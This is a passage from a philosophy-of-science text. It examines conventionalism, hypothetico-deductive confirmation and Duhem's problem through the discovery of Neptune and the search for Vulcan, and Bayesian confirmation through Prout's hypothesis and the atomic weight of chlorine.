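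These theories support the weaker kind of conventionalism better than any invented force does. A physicist who says that spacetime is curved and one who says that it is flat but has torsion can agree about every observation. But the theories don't restore Euclidean geometry, since rods laid round the Earth or the Sun give the same non-Euclidean results in all three versions. In other theories of gravity, the formulation can affect what counts as geometry. *Deflating the Spacetime-Matter Dichotomy* (2025) describes theories with an additional field that belongs to spacetime in one formulation and to matter in another.

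### Convenience as a rule

The conventionalist's amended rule is to accept the most convenient combination of geometry and physics that fits the evidence. Convenience can't just mean familiarity, because then the people in Poincaré's cold sphere and their visitors would be right to accept different theories forever.

Hilary Putnam's criticism of conventionalism suggests a firmer test of whether a definition of distance is convenient. The force of a stretched spring is proportional to the distance it has stretched. If we adopt an eccentric definition of distance, the force becomes proportional to some complicated function of the new distance, and that function is what we used to call length. Every other law that involves distance becomes more complicated in the same way. Putnam took this as a reason to reject conventionalism, but a conventionalist can use it to explain what makes a definition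 inconvenient. It also explains why curved spacetime was worth adopting in 1915. The equations of the geometry became harder, but physicists did not have to correct every law about rods, clocks and light. The test helps less with teleparallel gravity, which keeps the same distances as general relativity.

Such a rule can only compare theories that someone has already worked out. In 1902 nobody had a theory of gravity in curved spacetime, so Poincaré was right to call Euclid's geometry the most convenient one available, but he had no grounds for adding that it would remain so.

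Poincaré thought that choosing a geometry made no claim about the world, so accepting one under this rule doesn't involve believing that space has that geometry, or that nature is simple. In this he kept to standard empiricism. But he thought that the laws of optics and electricity do make claims about the world. Any set of measurements can be generalised in endless ways, and he admitted that physicists who choose one generalisation presuppose that nature is unified and simple.

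## Neptune, Vulcan and the hypothetico-deductive method

Conventionalists can keep Euclid's geometry, whatever the measurements, by changing the physics that goes with it. Hypothetico-deductivists want theories to make predictions that can fail.

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice used Newton's law of gravitation to predict an unseen planet. He inferred that a planet lay beyond Uranus, and in 1846 an astronomer in Berlin found Neptune. He later inferred that something lay inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers searched for it for half a century without finding anything.

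### From a theory to a prediction

Let T be a theory, A the auxiliary assumptions and P a prediction. The method then has this form:

- T and A together entail P.
- If P turns out to be true, T gains support.
- If P turns out to be false, T and A are not both true.

Sprenger (2011), in *Hypothetico-Deductive Confirmation*, adds two conditions. T and A must be consistent, since a contradiction entails everything. And A must not entail P by itself, or P would count as confirming T even though we could have deduced P without T.

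As in the earlier example of the breaking thread, only the inference from a failed prediction is deductively valid. Karl Popper built his philosophy of science on this difference between failed and successful predictions. *Logical Positivism and Logical Empiricism* points out that the Vienna Circle had used verifiability to separate sense from nonsense, while Popper used falsifiability to separate science from everything else. On his account, a scientific theory has to rule out some statement about a particular place and time. Lakatos's example in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) is that there is a planet in a certain region at a certain time.

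Popper thought that refutations could be mistaken. Observers make errors, and their instruments depend on other theories, so scientists have to agree to accept an observation, much as a jury agrees on a verdict. He called a theory corroborated if it had survived serious attempts to refute it. The degree of corroboration depends on the number, variety and severity of the tests. A bold theory can be better corroborated than a cautious one because it rules out more possible observations.

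### Neptune

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from the pull of the Sun and the other known planets. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, quote Le Verrier's list of proposed explanations. These included resistance from an ether filling space, a large satellite, an unknown planet, and a law of gravitation that "could lose something of its rigour" so far from the Sun. Le Verrier complained that people had picked whichever explanation they liked.

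Astronomers usually started from a planet's mass and orbit and calculated its pull on its neighbours. Le Verrier had to work backwards from the disturbance of Uranus to a planet that could have caused it. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope where Le Verrier had specified and found Neptune within one degree (about twice the width of the Moon) of the calculated position. John Couch Adams had made a similar calculation in England, but according to Berche and Medina, his predicted position was about ten degrees off.

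The motion of Uranus wasn't enough to determine both the mass and the distance of the unseen planet. Smith notes that Le Verrier and Adams both gave it much too large a mass and a distinctly elongated orbit, though Neptune's is nearly circular. They got its direction roughly right mostly because the observations happened to span 1821, when Uranus overtook Neptune. Until then Neptune had been pulling Uranus forward, and afterwards it pulled it back.

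Galle could see Neptune as a disc, whereas a star would have shown only a point. Astronomers then found old observations in which people had mistaken Neptune for a star, and used them to work out its true orbit. Neptune also turned out to have a small effect on Saturn that nobody had noticed.

### Mercury's missing arcseconds

Astronomers had struggled to predict Mercury's motion for much longer. Mercury crosses the face of the Sun several times a century, and each crossing gives an exact test of the tables used to predict its position. Sheehan and Misch (2016), in *A special centennial*, report that the tables were a day out for the crossing of 1707. In 1786 they were wrong by 53 minutes, and all but one of the astronomers in Paris stopped watching too soon. Le Verrier predicted the crossing of 1845 to within 16 seconds, but he was so dissatisfied with this result that he stopped the printing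 of his tables.

Le Verrier published a full theory of Mercury's motion in 1859, having found that the planet's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, was moving round the Sun slightly faster than Newtonian theory predicted. The excess was 38 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb repeated the work with more observations and got 43 arcseconds. At that rate, the excess would take about three million years to carry the perihelion once round the Sun.

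Astronomers could detect so small a motion only after subtracting much larger ones. Berche and Medina list modern values for all the known contributions, rounded here:

| Cause | Motion of the perihelion (arcseconds a century) |
|---|---|
| Slow wobble of the Earth's axis | 5,025.6 |
| Venus | 277.9 |
| Jupiter | 153.6 |
| Earth | 90.0 |
| Saturn | 7.3 |
| Mars | 2.5 |
| Uranus, Neptune and the Sun's shape | 0.2 |
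| Total | 5,557.2 |
| Observed | 5,599.7 |
| Unexplained | 42.6 |

The largest item isn't a motion of Mercury at all. It comes from measuring directions against the Earth's axis, which is itself turning.

Even the 38 arcseconds depended on Le Verrier's choice between two explanations. He had five crossings in May and eight in November. The November ones needed only small corrections, but the May ones needed larger corrections that grew with time. Either a moving perihelion or a changing orbital shape could produce this pattern. According to *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011), he ignored the change of shape and justified this with 397 other observations of Mercury from Paris.

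### The search for Vulcan

PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't* says astronomers were delighted by Le Verrier's result, because an unexplained motion could lead to a discovery. Le Verrier worked out that a single planet halfway between Mercury and the Sun would need about as much mass as Mercury. It would also be brighter than Mercury, and he couldn't see how everyone had missed it during total eclipses. He therefore thought a ring of small bodies was more likely, and asked astronomers to watch the Sun for tiny moving spots.

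A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault wrote to him a few months later to say that he had seen one the previous March. Le Verrier went to the doctor's village, questioned him, and came away convinced. He calculated an orbit for the new planet and named it Vulcan. (Another astronomer, who disliked Le Verrier, said he had been watching the Sun from Brazil at that very moment and had seen nothing.)

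*Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) finds that a Vulcan with one-seventeenth of Mercury's mass, even if it had existed, would have been far too small to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. With the most favourable orbit, Vulcan would have needed 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people might have noticed such a planet in antiquity.

Astronomers looked for Vulcan anyway at the eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869. In 1878 James Watson, who had discovered many asteroids, observed an eclipse from Wyoming. He had memorised the positions of all the fairly bright stars near the Sun, and during the eclipse he saw two reddish objects that he came to think were planets. Lewis Swift reported an unknown object from Denver. But after both men corrected their positions, the sightings no longer matched, so neither confirmed the other. Watson's rival Christian Peters argued that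 Watson had seen two ordinary stars and marked their positions badly in the dark, and most astronomers agreed.

Watson spent thousands of his own dollars on an underground telescope to look for Vulcan in daylight, but died in 1880 before it was ready. His successor, Edward Holden, finished it but never saw a star through it. Holden also searched for Vulcan during the eclipse of 1883, and then declared the question settled. Others kept looking until 1908, when Charles Perrine photographed 300 stars around the eclipsed Sun and identified all of them.

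### Changing the law instead

In *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* (1894), Asaph Hall, the discoverer of Mars's moons, wrote that no explanation of Mercury's motion remained. He also dismissed two alternatives to Vulcan. A law of force borrowed from electrical theory explained only a small part of the motion. A flattened Sun would have helped explain it, but measurements showed that the Sun is almost perfectly round.

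Hall proposed changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016. This moves the perihelion forward by about 0.104 arcseconds on each orbit, according to the formula Newton had used to check the planets' aphelia. Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times a century, so the total is the required 43 arcseconds.

But a law of gravitation has to hold for every body. The Moon goes round the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so the same exponent would move the nearest point of its orbit forward an extra 139 arcseconds in that time. Sheehan and Misch report that this ruled out Hall's idea, and Berche and Medina add that the idea also gave wrong results for the other planets. Hugo von Seeliger later suggested that clouds of fine dust around the Sun were pulling on Mercury. This satisfied Newcomb that astronomers could keep Newton's law.

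The anomaly outlasted all these proposals until 1915, when Einstein derived it from general relativity.

### Duhem's problem

Duhem's problem is that a failed prediction doesn't show whether the theory or an auxiliary assumption is wrong. The searches for Neptune and Vulcan illustrate it well because the reasoning was the same in both. Newton's theory and a list of the bodies in the solar system together entailed a path for a planet, and the planet didn't follow it, so either the theory or the list was wrong. Le Verrier blamed the list each time. He was right about Uranus but wrong about Mercury, and logic alone could not have shown him whether the theory or the list was at fault in either case.

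Discrepancies between prediction and observation could also come from the clock or the data. The Moon appeared to be speeding up slightly over the centuries, and in the 1850s Adams found that gravity accounted for only about half of the effect. Part of the rest was only apparent, because the tides are slowing the Earth's rotation, which astronomers had been using to measure time. For much of the twentieth century, some astronomers looked for a further planet because Uranus still seemed to stray from its predicted orbit. In 1993 Myles Standish showed that this discrepancy disappeared with a better value for Neptune's mass and a readjusted orbit for Uranus.

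Sprenger replies to Duhem that we can test the auxiliary assumptions separately. This often works. Somebody could have explained Le Verrier's 38 arcseconds by assuming that Venus was about 14 per cent heavier, but Venus also pulls on the Earth and Mars, so a heavier Venus would have made the calculations for those planets wrong.

Every calculation of an orbit assumes that no important force or body has been left out, and this assumption is harder to test. Smith credits the philosopher Carl Hempel with pointing out in 1980 that it isn't part of the theory of gravity. The main evidence for it is that calculations based on it have agreed with observation, but the calculation for Mercury did not. Astronomers could rule out a planet of a given size at a given distance, but they couldn't search for everything that might exist.

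### Popper's ban on ad hoc repairs

Popper knew that scientists can always save a theory by adding an assumption, and called such rescues conventionalist stratagems. He allowed a new assumption if it gave scientists more ways to find out whether they were wrong, but not if it only removed the difficulty.

Neptune passes this test, since Galle knew from Le Verrier's assumption where to point the telescope. Vulcan also passes. It implied dark spots crossing the Sun and a point of light beside it during eclipses, and astronomers could look for both. Hall chose his exponent purely to fit Mercury, but it had consequences for the Moon, so it could also be refuted. Only Seeliger's dust might not pass. He could connect it with the zodiacal light, the faint glow of sunlit dust in the night sky, but he had a good deal of freedom in choosing how the dust was arranged.

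The rule is sensible, and Smith's account of what astronomers did comes close to it. They expected the cause of any discrepancy to make some other difference they could check. The rule identifies repairs worth testing, and Vulcan was one of them, but it does not settle what to think of Newton's law when the tests fail.

In 1934 Popper wrote that scientists should in general treat a well-tested refutation as final. Astronomers who followed this rule would have given up Newton's law in the nineteenth century because of Mercury's orbit, when they had nothing to replace it with. They would have given it up even earlier because of Uranus's orbit, just before the law's greatest success, the prediction of Neptune. Popper later admitted that sticking to a theory for as long as possible has its uses, because otherwise nobody would find out how strong it is.

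### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos thought we should judge research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories with a common "hard core". In Newton's programme, the core was the laws of motion and gravitation. Around it was a "protective belt" of other assumptions, such as those about planets, masses and instruments. When a prediction failed, Newtonians changed these assumptions and kept the laws.

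Lakatos illustrated this with an imaginary planet that strays from its path. A Newtonian suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it. When nobody can see the second planet, the Newtonian suggests that a dust cloud is hiding it, and proposes sending a satellite to find the cloud. When the satellite finds no cloud, the Newtonian blames the satellite's instruments. Lakatos had no objection to this, provided that each new version of the theory predicted something the last one didn't, and that some of these predictions came true. He called a programme progressive if it met these conditions, and degenerating if its changes only reinterpreted failures after the event.

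By this standard, Neptune was a clear success. The Vulcan hypothesis was a theoretical advance because it made new predictions, but none of them came true. This failure was not enough to reject the programme, since Lakatos required only occasional successes.

Alan Musgrave objected that Newtonians had never agreed to protect the core. Alexis Clairaut had been ready to change the law of gravity in the 1740s to account for the Moon's motion, and Hall tried changing it to account for Mercury's. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, accepts the objection and suggests a better reason why Newtonians were usually reluctant to change the law. The surface of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so anything that spreads out evenly from a point, such as light, weakens with the square of the distance. Nobody had a similar explanation for Hall's exponent of 2.00000016. Allan's account fits the history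 better than a decision to treat the core as irrefutable. But it also means that astronomers preferred the inverse-square law partly because it made sense to them, and not only because of the evidence.

### What an astronomer could have done in 1880

Suppose an astronomer in 1880 had asked whether to keep accepting Newton's law. Astronomers had just failed to confirm the planets Watson reported, and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit had been known for 21 years.

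Popper's ban on ad hoc repairs would have helped astronomers choose their next observation. Following it, they would have looked for Vulcan at another eclipse instead of positing an undetectable body. His rule about refutations would not have helped, for the reasons above.

Lakatos would have rightly advised astronomers in 1880 to keep Newton's law, because he held that scientists should never eliminate a theory until they have a better one, and there was no rival. But he would have given the same advice if the anomaly had been ten times as large, or if astronomers had already searched for a century. He set no limit on how long a theory could fail before scientists should abandon it, and he admitted that people recognise a crucial experiment only with hindsight, often decades later. He thought that even if Mercury's orbit refuted Newton's theory, scientists rejected the theory only because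 of Einstein's. His account would not have helped an astronomer decide whether an unseen planet explained Mercury's anomaly, as one had explained Uranus's, or whether the cause was something new.

The astronomer did have one useful piece of evidence, the record of earlier discrepancies. Clairaut had explained the motion of the Moon's orbit without changing the law, and Le Verrier had done the same for Uranus. It was reasonable to expect that Mercury would turn out the same way. But Smith finds that of all the widely recognised discrepancies in three centuries of research on gravity, only Mercury's overturned the theory. Reasoning from past successes to the next case is also induction, which Popper rejected. Bayesians can use the record when they assign prior probabilities to the law and each auxiliary assumption.

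### The tacking problem

The hypothetico-deductive account also has a difficulty with successful predictions, because a theory that entails a result still entails it when joined to any other claim. Newton's law and Le Verrier's assumptions entailed that Galle would find a planet in a certain part of the sky. The same prediction follows if we replace Newton's law with "Newton's law holds and there is a city under the Atlantic". By the schema, Galle's discovery therefore supports this longer theory as well.

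Counting evidence for one claim as evidence for a pair of claims causes a problem. People rely on the consequences of theories they accept, so it is natural to hold that evidence for a theory is also evidence for whatever follows from it. The existence of the city follows from the longer theory, so Galle's observation would be evidence for the city too, and the same argument would make almost anything evidence for almost anything else.

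We can also tack irrelevant material onto the evidence. If Newton's law and its auxiliary assumptions entail that there is a planet in that part of the sky, they also entail that either there is a planet there or Galle was left-handed. Somebody who knew nothing about the sky but learned that Galle was left-handed would then have evidence for Newton's law.

### Repairs by relevance

Gerhard Schurz proposed a test for irrelevant material. In the inference from "there is a planet there" to "there is a planet there or Galle was left-handed", we can replace "left-handed" with any other description and the inference is still valid, so that part of the conclusion is irrelevant. A similar test removes the city from the premises. Sprenger points out that "there is a planet there or there is a planet there" fails the test, because we can replace one half of it with anything, even though it means the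 same as "there is a planet there". Schurz has technical remedies for this, but they make his account somewhat more complicated.

Ken Gemes starts from the idea that some consequences of a statement aren't part of its content. For example, "the lamp is on" entails "the lamp is on or the bell is ringing". But the second statement would also be true if the lamp were off and the bell were ringing, which is incompatible with the first. Gemes therefore doesn't count the second statement as part of the first's content. More exactly, a consequence is part of a statement's content only if every way of making the consequence true, using only the facts relevant to it, can be extended to a way of making the statement true.

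We next divide the theory into separate axioms, each part of its content and none redundant. The evidence supports only the axioms needed to deduce it. Galle's discovery therefore supports Newton's law but not the claim about the city.

Gemes (2005), in *Hypothetico-Deductivism*, defends this against an example from Park. The example is a theory with two axioms: all dogs are mammals, and if Lassie is a mammal, it is raining in Seoul. We know that Lassie is a dog, and we learn that it is raining in Seoul. Since we need both axioms to deduce the rain, the rain supports the claim that dogs are mammals. Gemes accepts this result, but only relative to a theory that contains the second axiom, and attributes the strangeness of the result to that axiom.

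That reply is fair, but it shows that the repair removes claims that play no part in a deduction and does nothing about bad claims that do. Le Verrier used his elongated orbit for Neptune to calculate where Galle should look, so the orbit was not an idle addition like the city under the Atlantic. On Gemes's account, whether Galle's discovery supported the orbit depends on how finely we divide the theory. If we separate the planet's direction in 1846 from the rest of its orbit, the rest may get no support. Astronomers would want that answer, but they knew this was the right division only once they had the true orbit.

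Sprenger also objects that the natural set of axioms isn't always clear, and proposes a definition that avoids choosing one. This definition requires that the theory can be divided into parts, each of which a failed prediction would have threatened. Moretti, in *The tacking by disjunction paradox*, doubts that Gemes has properly solved the problem of irrelevant additions to the evidence. On balance, the repairs work on the standard examples, which is enough to answer the charge that the method is hopeless. They don't make the method complete, and Gemes doesn't claim that they do.

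### Degrees of support and statistical hypotheses

The schema treats every successful prediction alike. Suppose Le Verrier had predicted only that another planet lay somewhere in the zodiac, the band of sky where all the known planets move. Galle's discovery would have confirmed that prediction too. A point chosen at random along the zodiac has only one chance in 180 of falling within a degree of the planet, so Le Verrier's actual prediction deserved far more credit. Popper could call it a more severe test, but his notion of corroboration was never meant to show how likely a theory is to be right, which people need to know when deciding whether to rely on it.

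Sprenger answers that scientists often agree that a result supports a theory while disagreeing about how probable the theory is. The deductive link between theory and result explains their agreement. This is a good reason to keep the schema as part of an account of evidence, but the schema still lacks degrees of support.

Statistical hypotheses are a more serious problem, because they don't entail any particular result. A fair coin could give any sequence of results, even 1,000 heads in 1,000 tosses, so no result can refute the hypothesis that a coin is fair by logic alone. Popper proposed that scientists decide to treat some very improbable results as refutations. Statisticians do something similar with significance tests. In 1,000 tosses, a fair coin will give at least 560 heads or at least 560 tails only about once in 6,000 trials, so if a coin gives 560 heads, most people will reject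 the hypothesis that it is fair.

This needs rules that the schema doesn't contain. One rule must specify how improbable a result has to be to count against the hypothesis. Another must specify which feature of the result to look at, because every particular sequence of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is equally improbable, including those with exactly 500 heads.

Even the tests of Newton's law were partly statistical, because every observation of a planet contains some error. In 1895 Newcomb compared theory and observation for the four inner planets and listed the discrepancies that worried him. He measured them in probable errors (a probable error is the margin that chance errors exceed half the time). Mercury's perihelion was out by 29 probable errors, too many to put down to chance. The direction in which Venus's orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's was out by three. If the errors follow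 the usual bell curve, a gap at least that large turns up by chance about once in 23 measurements, and Newcomb was checking several quantities for each planet. The physicist Harold Jeffreys nevertheless took the Venus discrepancy seriously enough to question general relativity, which didn't explain it. When R. L. Duncombe recalculated the motion of Venus in the 1950s, the discrepancy disappeared.

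## The atomic weight of chlorine and Bayesianism

Harold Jeffreys, who took the discrepancy in Venus's orbit seriously, later became one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics. Bayesians compare hypotheses with each other, so they don't need a rule about how improbable a result must be to refute a hypothesis. Any particular sequence of 1,000 tosses with 560 heads is extremely improbable if the coin is fair. But it is about 1,360 times more probable if the coin has a 56 per cent chance of landing heads, so the Bayes factor strongly favours a biased coin.

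Bayesians also claim to solve Duhem's problem, and one of their main examples is the atomic weight of chlorine. Some nineteenth-century chemists believed it had to be a whole number but kept measuring a fractional value. Bayesians say they can calculate whether those chemists should have blamed their theory or their measurements.

### Degrees of belief and bets

Most Bayesian philosophers interpret the probabilities in Bayes' theorem as a person's degrees of belief. *Epistemology, Probability, and Science*, an open textbook chapter, contrasts this with the traditional view that people either believe a claim or don't. Degrees of belief run from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty. If two claims can't both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities.

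The usual argument for these rules, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, is about betting. Suppose a chemist believes a hypothesis to degree 0.9. The chemist then regards 90 pence as a fair price, for buyer or seller, for a ticket that pays £1 if the hypothesis is true. If the same chemist believes to degree 0.3 that the hypothesis is false, 30 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it is false. A bookmaker sells the chemist both tickets for £1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so the chemist loses 20 pence whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A bookmaker can construct one against anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but not against someone who follows them.

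Bayes' theorem follows from these rules and the definition of conditional probability, but it only relates degrees of belief held at one time. Bayesians add a rule for changing them, called conditionalisation. When you learn E and nothing else, your new probability for H should equal your old P(H|E). Some philosophers regard this rule as optional. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, insists that it is compulsory, because a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who systematically departs from it.

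For example, a chemist thinks an experiment has an even chance of a positive result. The chemist's probability for a hypothesis, given a positive result, is 0.8, but the chemist plans to adopt a probability of only 0.6 if that result occurs. Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells the chemist two tickets. The first costs 80 pence and pays £1 if the hypothesis is true, with a refund if the result is negative. The second costs 10 pence and pays 20 pence if the result is positive. If the result is positive, the bookmaker buys the first ticket back for 60 pence, which the chemist now considers fair. The chemist loses 20 pence on the first ticket and gains 10 pence on the second. If the result is negative, the chemist gets a refund on the first ticket and loses the 10 pence paid for the second. The chemist therefore loses 10 pence whatever the result.

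The trick works only if the bookmaker knows the plan in advance, so a chemist who departs from the rule on impulse is safe. It's also unclear what bets have to do with laws of nature. Somebody who bet that all atomic weights are whole numbers could lose but could never finally win, because there might always be another element to measure. *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter, adds that a bet forces a decision, while scientists can put off deciding forever, and that some scientists work on a theory because they hope to refute it. The argument is more convincing if the bets are only a way to expose an inconsistency. The chemist in the first example has valued the same pair of tickets at £1.20 and also at £1, because the pair is certain to pay exactly £1.

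### Confirmation, ravens and shoes

On the Bayesian account, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, even if that probability remains low. This happens when the evidence is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

This definition makes the tacking problem much less serious, because for Bayesians, evidence that supports a theory doesn't have to support everything that follows from it. Galle's discovery of Neptune raised the probability of "Newton's law holds and there is a city under the Atlantic" because it raised the probability of Newton's law, but it didn't change the probability of the city.

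The raven paradox, which Carl Hempel made famous in the 1940s, takes more work to resolve. A black raven seems to support the law that all ravens are black. In the same way, a white shoe should support the law that everything that isn't black isn't a raven. But the two laws are logically equivalent, so the shoe should also support the law about ravens, and we could gather evidence for that law without looking at any birds.

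Bayesians usually accept that the shoe can support the law, but only very slightly. Imagine a region containing a million objects, of which 1,000 are ravens and 900,000 are other things that aren't black. Either all the ravens are black or a tenth of them are white, and we give each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. We then catch a raven at random, and it is black. The likelihood of this is 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second, so the probability that all ravens are black rises to 0.526.

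Suppose instead that we choose a non-black object at random and find that it isn't a raven. If all ravens are black, this result was certain. If 100 of them are white, its probability was 900,000/900,100, or 0.99989. The probability of the law rises only to 0.50003. We would have to examine about 950 non-black objects to learn as much as we learned from one raven, and many more in the real world, where ravens are a far smaller share of things.

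The result depends on how we chose the object. If we pick up something we already know is a shoe and check its colour, the law gets no support, because the colour of shoes has nothing to do with either hypothesis. I. J. Good, a British statistician, showed in 1967 that even a black raven can count against the law. Suppose we live in one of two worlds, each with a million birds of other kinds. One has 100 ravens, all black, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and a single white one. A bird chosen at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so if we find one, we are probably in that world, where the law is false. Inductivists who think a law always gains support from its instances can't allow for this.

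### When opinions converge

If the probabilities are personal opinions, people who start with different opinions may never agree. Bayesians reply that evidence gradually outweighs the starting opinions. The two bakers in the earlier example still disagreed widely about the thermostat after three burnt batches, but after seven in a row both their probabilities would be above 0.95.

Mathematicians have proved general results of this kind. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved one in 1962 about two people who update by conditionalisation on the same growing body of evidence. If the two agree at the start about which events have probability zero, each is certain that their forecasts of future evidence will become arbitrarily close. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that, under suitable conditions, the probability of the true hypothesis also approaches 1.

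The condition about zero matters because conditionalisation can't raise a probability from zero. A baker who is certain that the thermostat works will still be certain after a thousand burnt batches. The second theorem also requires evidence that would eventually distinguish between the hypotheses. If a faulty thermostat and a faulty dial would burn batches equally often, burnt batches will never show which one is faulty. Neither theorem specifies how long convergence will take. The certainty of converging is calculated from the opinions of the people involved, so it doesn't guarantee that they will reach the truth.

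### Prout's whole numbers

William Prout, an English physician, published a paper in 1815 on the densities of gases and the weights of atoms. He concluded that the densities of oxygen and nitrogen were exactly 16 and 14 times that of hydrogen, and listed whole numbers for a dozen other elements. He was so unsure of his conclusions that he left his name off the paper. In a correction the next year, he suggested that hydrogen might be the primary matter that ancient philosophers had imagined. The historian William Brock treats these as two hypotheses, one that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's and the other that the other elements are made of hydrogen.

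Prout reached his figure for chlorine by adjusting somebody else's measurement. Humphry Davy had found that muriatic acid gas, now called hydrogen chloride, was 1.278 times as dense as air. Prout's calculated densities for oxygen and nitrogen were slightly higher than the measured ones, so he assumed that Davy's figure was too low in the same proportion and raised it to 1.2845. One volume of hydrogen and one of chlorine make two volumes of the gas, so the density of chlorine is

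2 × 1.2845 − 0.0694 = 2.4996

Prout called this 2.5, which is 36 times the density of hydrogen, 0.0694. With Davy's original figure, he would have got 35.83.

The notes in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* criticise this as too casual a reason for changing other people's data. They also show that the measurements were too rough to test the idea. Prout gave potassium a weight of 40, but an error of 1 per cent in one of his weighings could have made it 39 or 41. Le Moyne College's exercise set *Prout's hypothesis* puts the uncertainty in chlorine's density at about half the density of hydrogen. With errors that large, nobody could tell whether chlorine's weight was a whole number.

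Thomas Thomson, a chemist in Glasgow, made new measurements that supported Prout's hypothesis. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the leading analyst of the time, thought Thomson's book was so bad that the kindest thing his contemporaries could do was "to forget that it was ever published". At first, British chemists mostly sided with Prout, and French and German chemists with Berzelius. The British Association for the Advancement of Science asked Edward Turner to investigate, and in 1833 he found that the hypothesis was not exact.

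The hypothesis survived in altered forms. In 1843 Jean Charles de Marignac of Geneva found that chlorine weighed about 35.5 and proposed halving the unit, which had been the weight of hydrogen. Jean-Baptiste Dumas then reduced it to a quarter of hydrogen's weight for some elements. Agreement with the altered hypothesis was weaker evidence for it, because a weight was more likely to fit by chance. If a true weight could take any value, rounding it to two decimal places would give a whole number one time in 100, but a multiple of a quarter one time in 25.

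### Stas and Marignac

The Belgian chemist Jean Stas, in *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights*, wrote that he began his work with "an almost absolute confidence" in Prout's principle. He spent years comparing elements by several methods, and some of his early results agreed with Prout while others contradicted him. In 1860 he announced that the principle was "a pure illusion". His value for chlorine was 35.46.

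Stas's repeated measurements were consistent, with between 32.841 and 32.850 parts of chlorine for every 100 parts of silver. Prout's hypothesis required 32.870, even if chlorine's atomic weight was taken as 35.5. In *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights by J. S. Stas*, Marignac noted that the gaps between the measured values and Prout's were mostly six to eight times as large as the greatest differences within a series, and in two cases thirteen or fourteen times. He predicted that better experiments would not bring the figures closer to Prout's.

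Marignac nevertheless thought Stas had gone too far. If silver nitrate always contains a tiny excess of nitric acid, every careful analysis of it will give the same wrong answer. Repeating the analysis shows that the chemist worked accurately, but doesn't test the assumption that the compound is pure. The convergence theorems don't help here, because more evidence of the same kind can't separate the hypotheses. Marignac wanted measurements on quite different compounds. Stas had two independent routes to the atomic weight of silver, which gave 107.943 and 107.924, and Marignac had once got 107.968 from a third.

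His caution was justified. The modern value for silver is 107.87, so Stas's first figure was wrong by nearly four times the difference between the results of his two routes. Scientific American's *Atomic Weights* describes some of his mistakes, such as dropping dry salt into silver nitrate solution and expecting the precipitate to be free of trapped salt. But these errors were far too small to reconcile his results with a whole-number weight for chlorine.

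Marignac also argued that the weights were too close to Prout's numbers for this to be an accident. The seven weights Stas had measured differed from the nearest multiple of a half by about 0.06 on average. If the weights fell at random, seven of them would be that close only about once in 200 times. (The true probability is somewhat higher, because chemists had introduced the half unit to accommodate chlorine.) Marignac suggested that the elements might be built from one kind of matter after all, and that some unknown cause made an atom's weight differ slightly from the total weight of its parts.

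Physicists explained the fraction in the twentieth century. Chlorine has two isotopes, kinds of atom that behave almost identically in chemical reactions but have different weights. About 76 per cent of chlorine atoms weigh 34.97 on the modern scale and 24 per cent weigh 36.97, so the average is 35.45. Marignac's guess was also roughly right. Particles lose a little mass when they bind in a nucleus, so the lighter isotope weighs about 34.7 times as much as a hydrogen atom, not 35.

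### A probability for Prout

Howson and Urbach defend the Bayesian account in *Scientific reasoning* (2005, first published in 1989). They use chlorine to show why it could be rational for Prout and Thomson to keep the hypothesis and distrust the measurements. Their calculation uses the measured value of 35.83, which comes from Davy's unadjusted density. They assign a prior of 0.9 to Prout's hypothesis and 0.6 to the assumption that the measurements were reliable, and treat the two as independent.

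They next need the probability of the measured value in each case. If Prout was right and the measurements were reliable, it is 0, since chlorine would have come out as a whole number. If Prout was wrong, they make it 0.01. This is reasonable if the weight could be anything, because there are a hundred two-decimal values between 35 and 36. If Prout was right and the measurements were unreliable, they make it 0.02, because an imperfect measurement of a true weight of 36 is more likely to give a value close to 36.

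| Case | Prior | Probability of the measured value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prout right, measurements reliable | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Prout right, measurements unreliable | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 |
| Prout wrong, measurements reliable | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| Prout wrong, measurements unreliable | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

The products add up to 0.0082. Prout's hypothesis accounts for 0.0072 of this, so its posterior is 0.0072/0.0082, or 0.878. The posterior for reliable measurements is 0.0006/0.0082, or 0.073. The chemist's confidence in Prout's hypothesis has hardly changed, but confidence in the measurements has fallen sharply.

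The next table shows what happens with other priors and the same likelihoods.

| Prior for Prout | Prior for the measurements | Posterior for Prout | Posterior for the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.878 | 0.073 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.84 |

Howson and Urbach mention the second row as a sign that their result is robust. The third row is less favorable to them, because a chemist who started out undecided about Prout's hypothesis would end up thinking that both the hypothesis and the measurements were probably wrong. In each of the first four rows, the evidence multiplies the odds on Prout's hypothesis by 0.8, so the large differences between its posteriors come from the priors.

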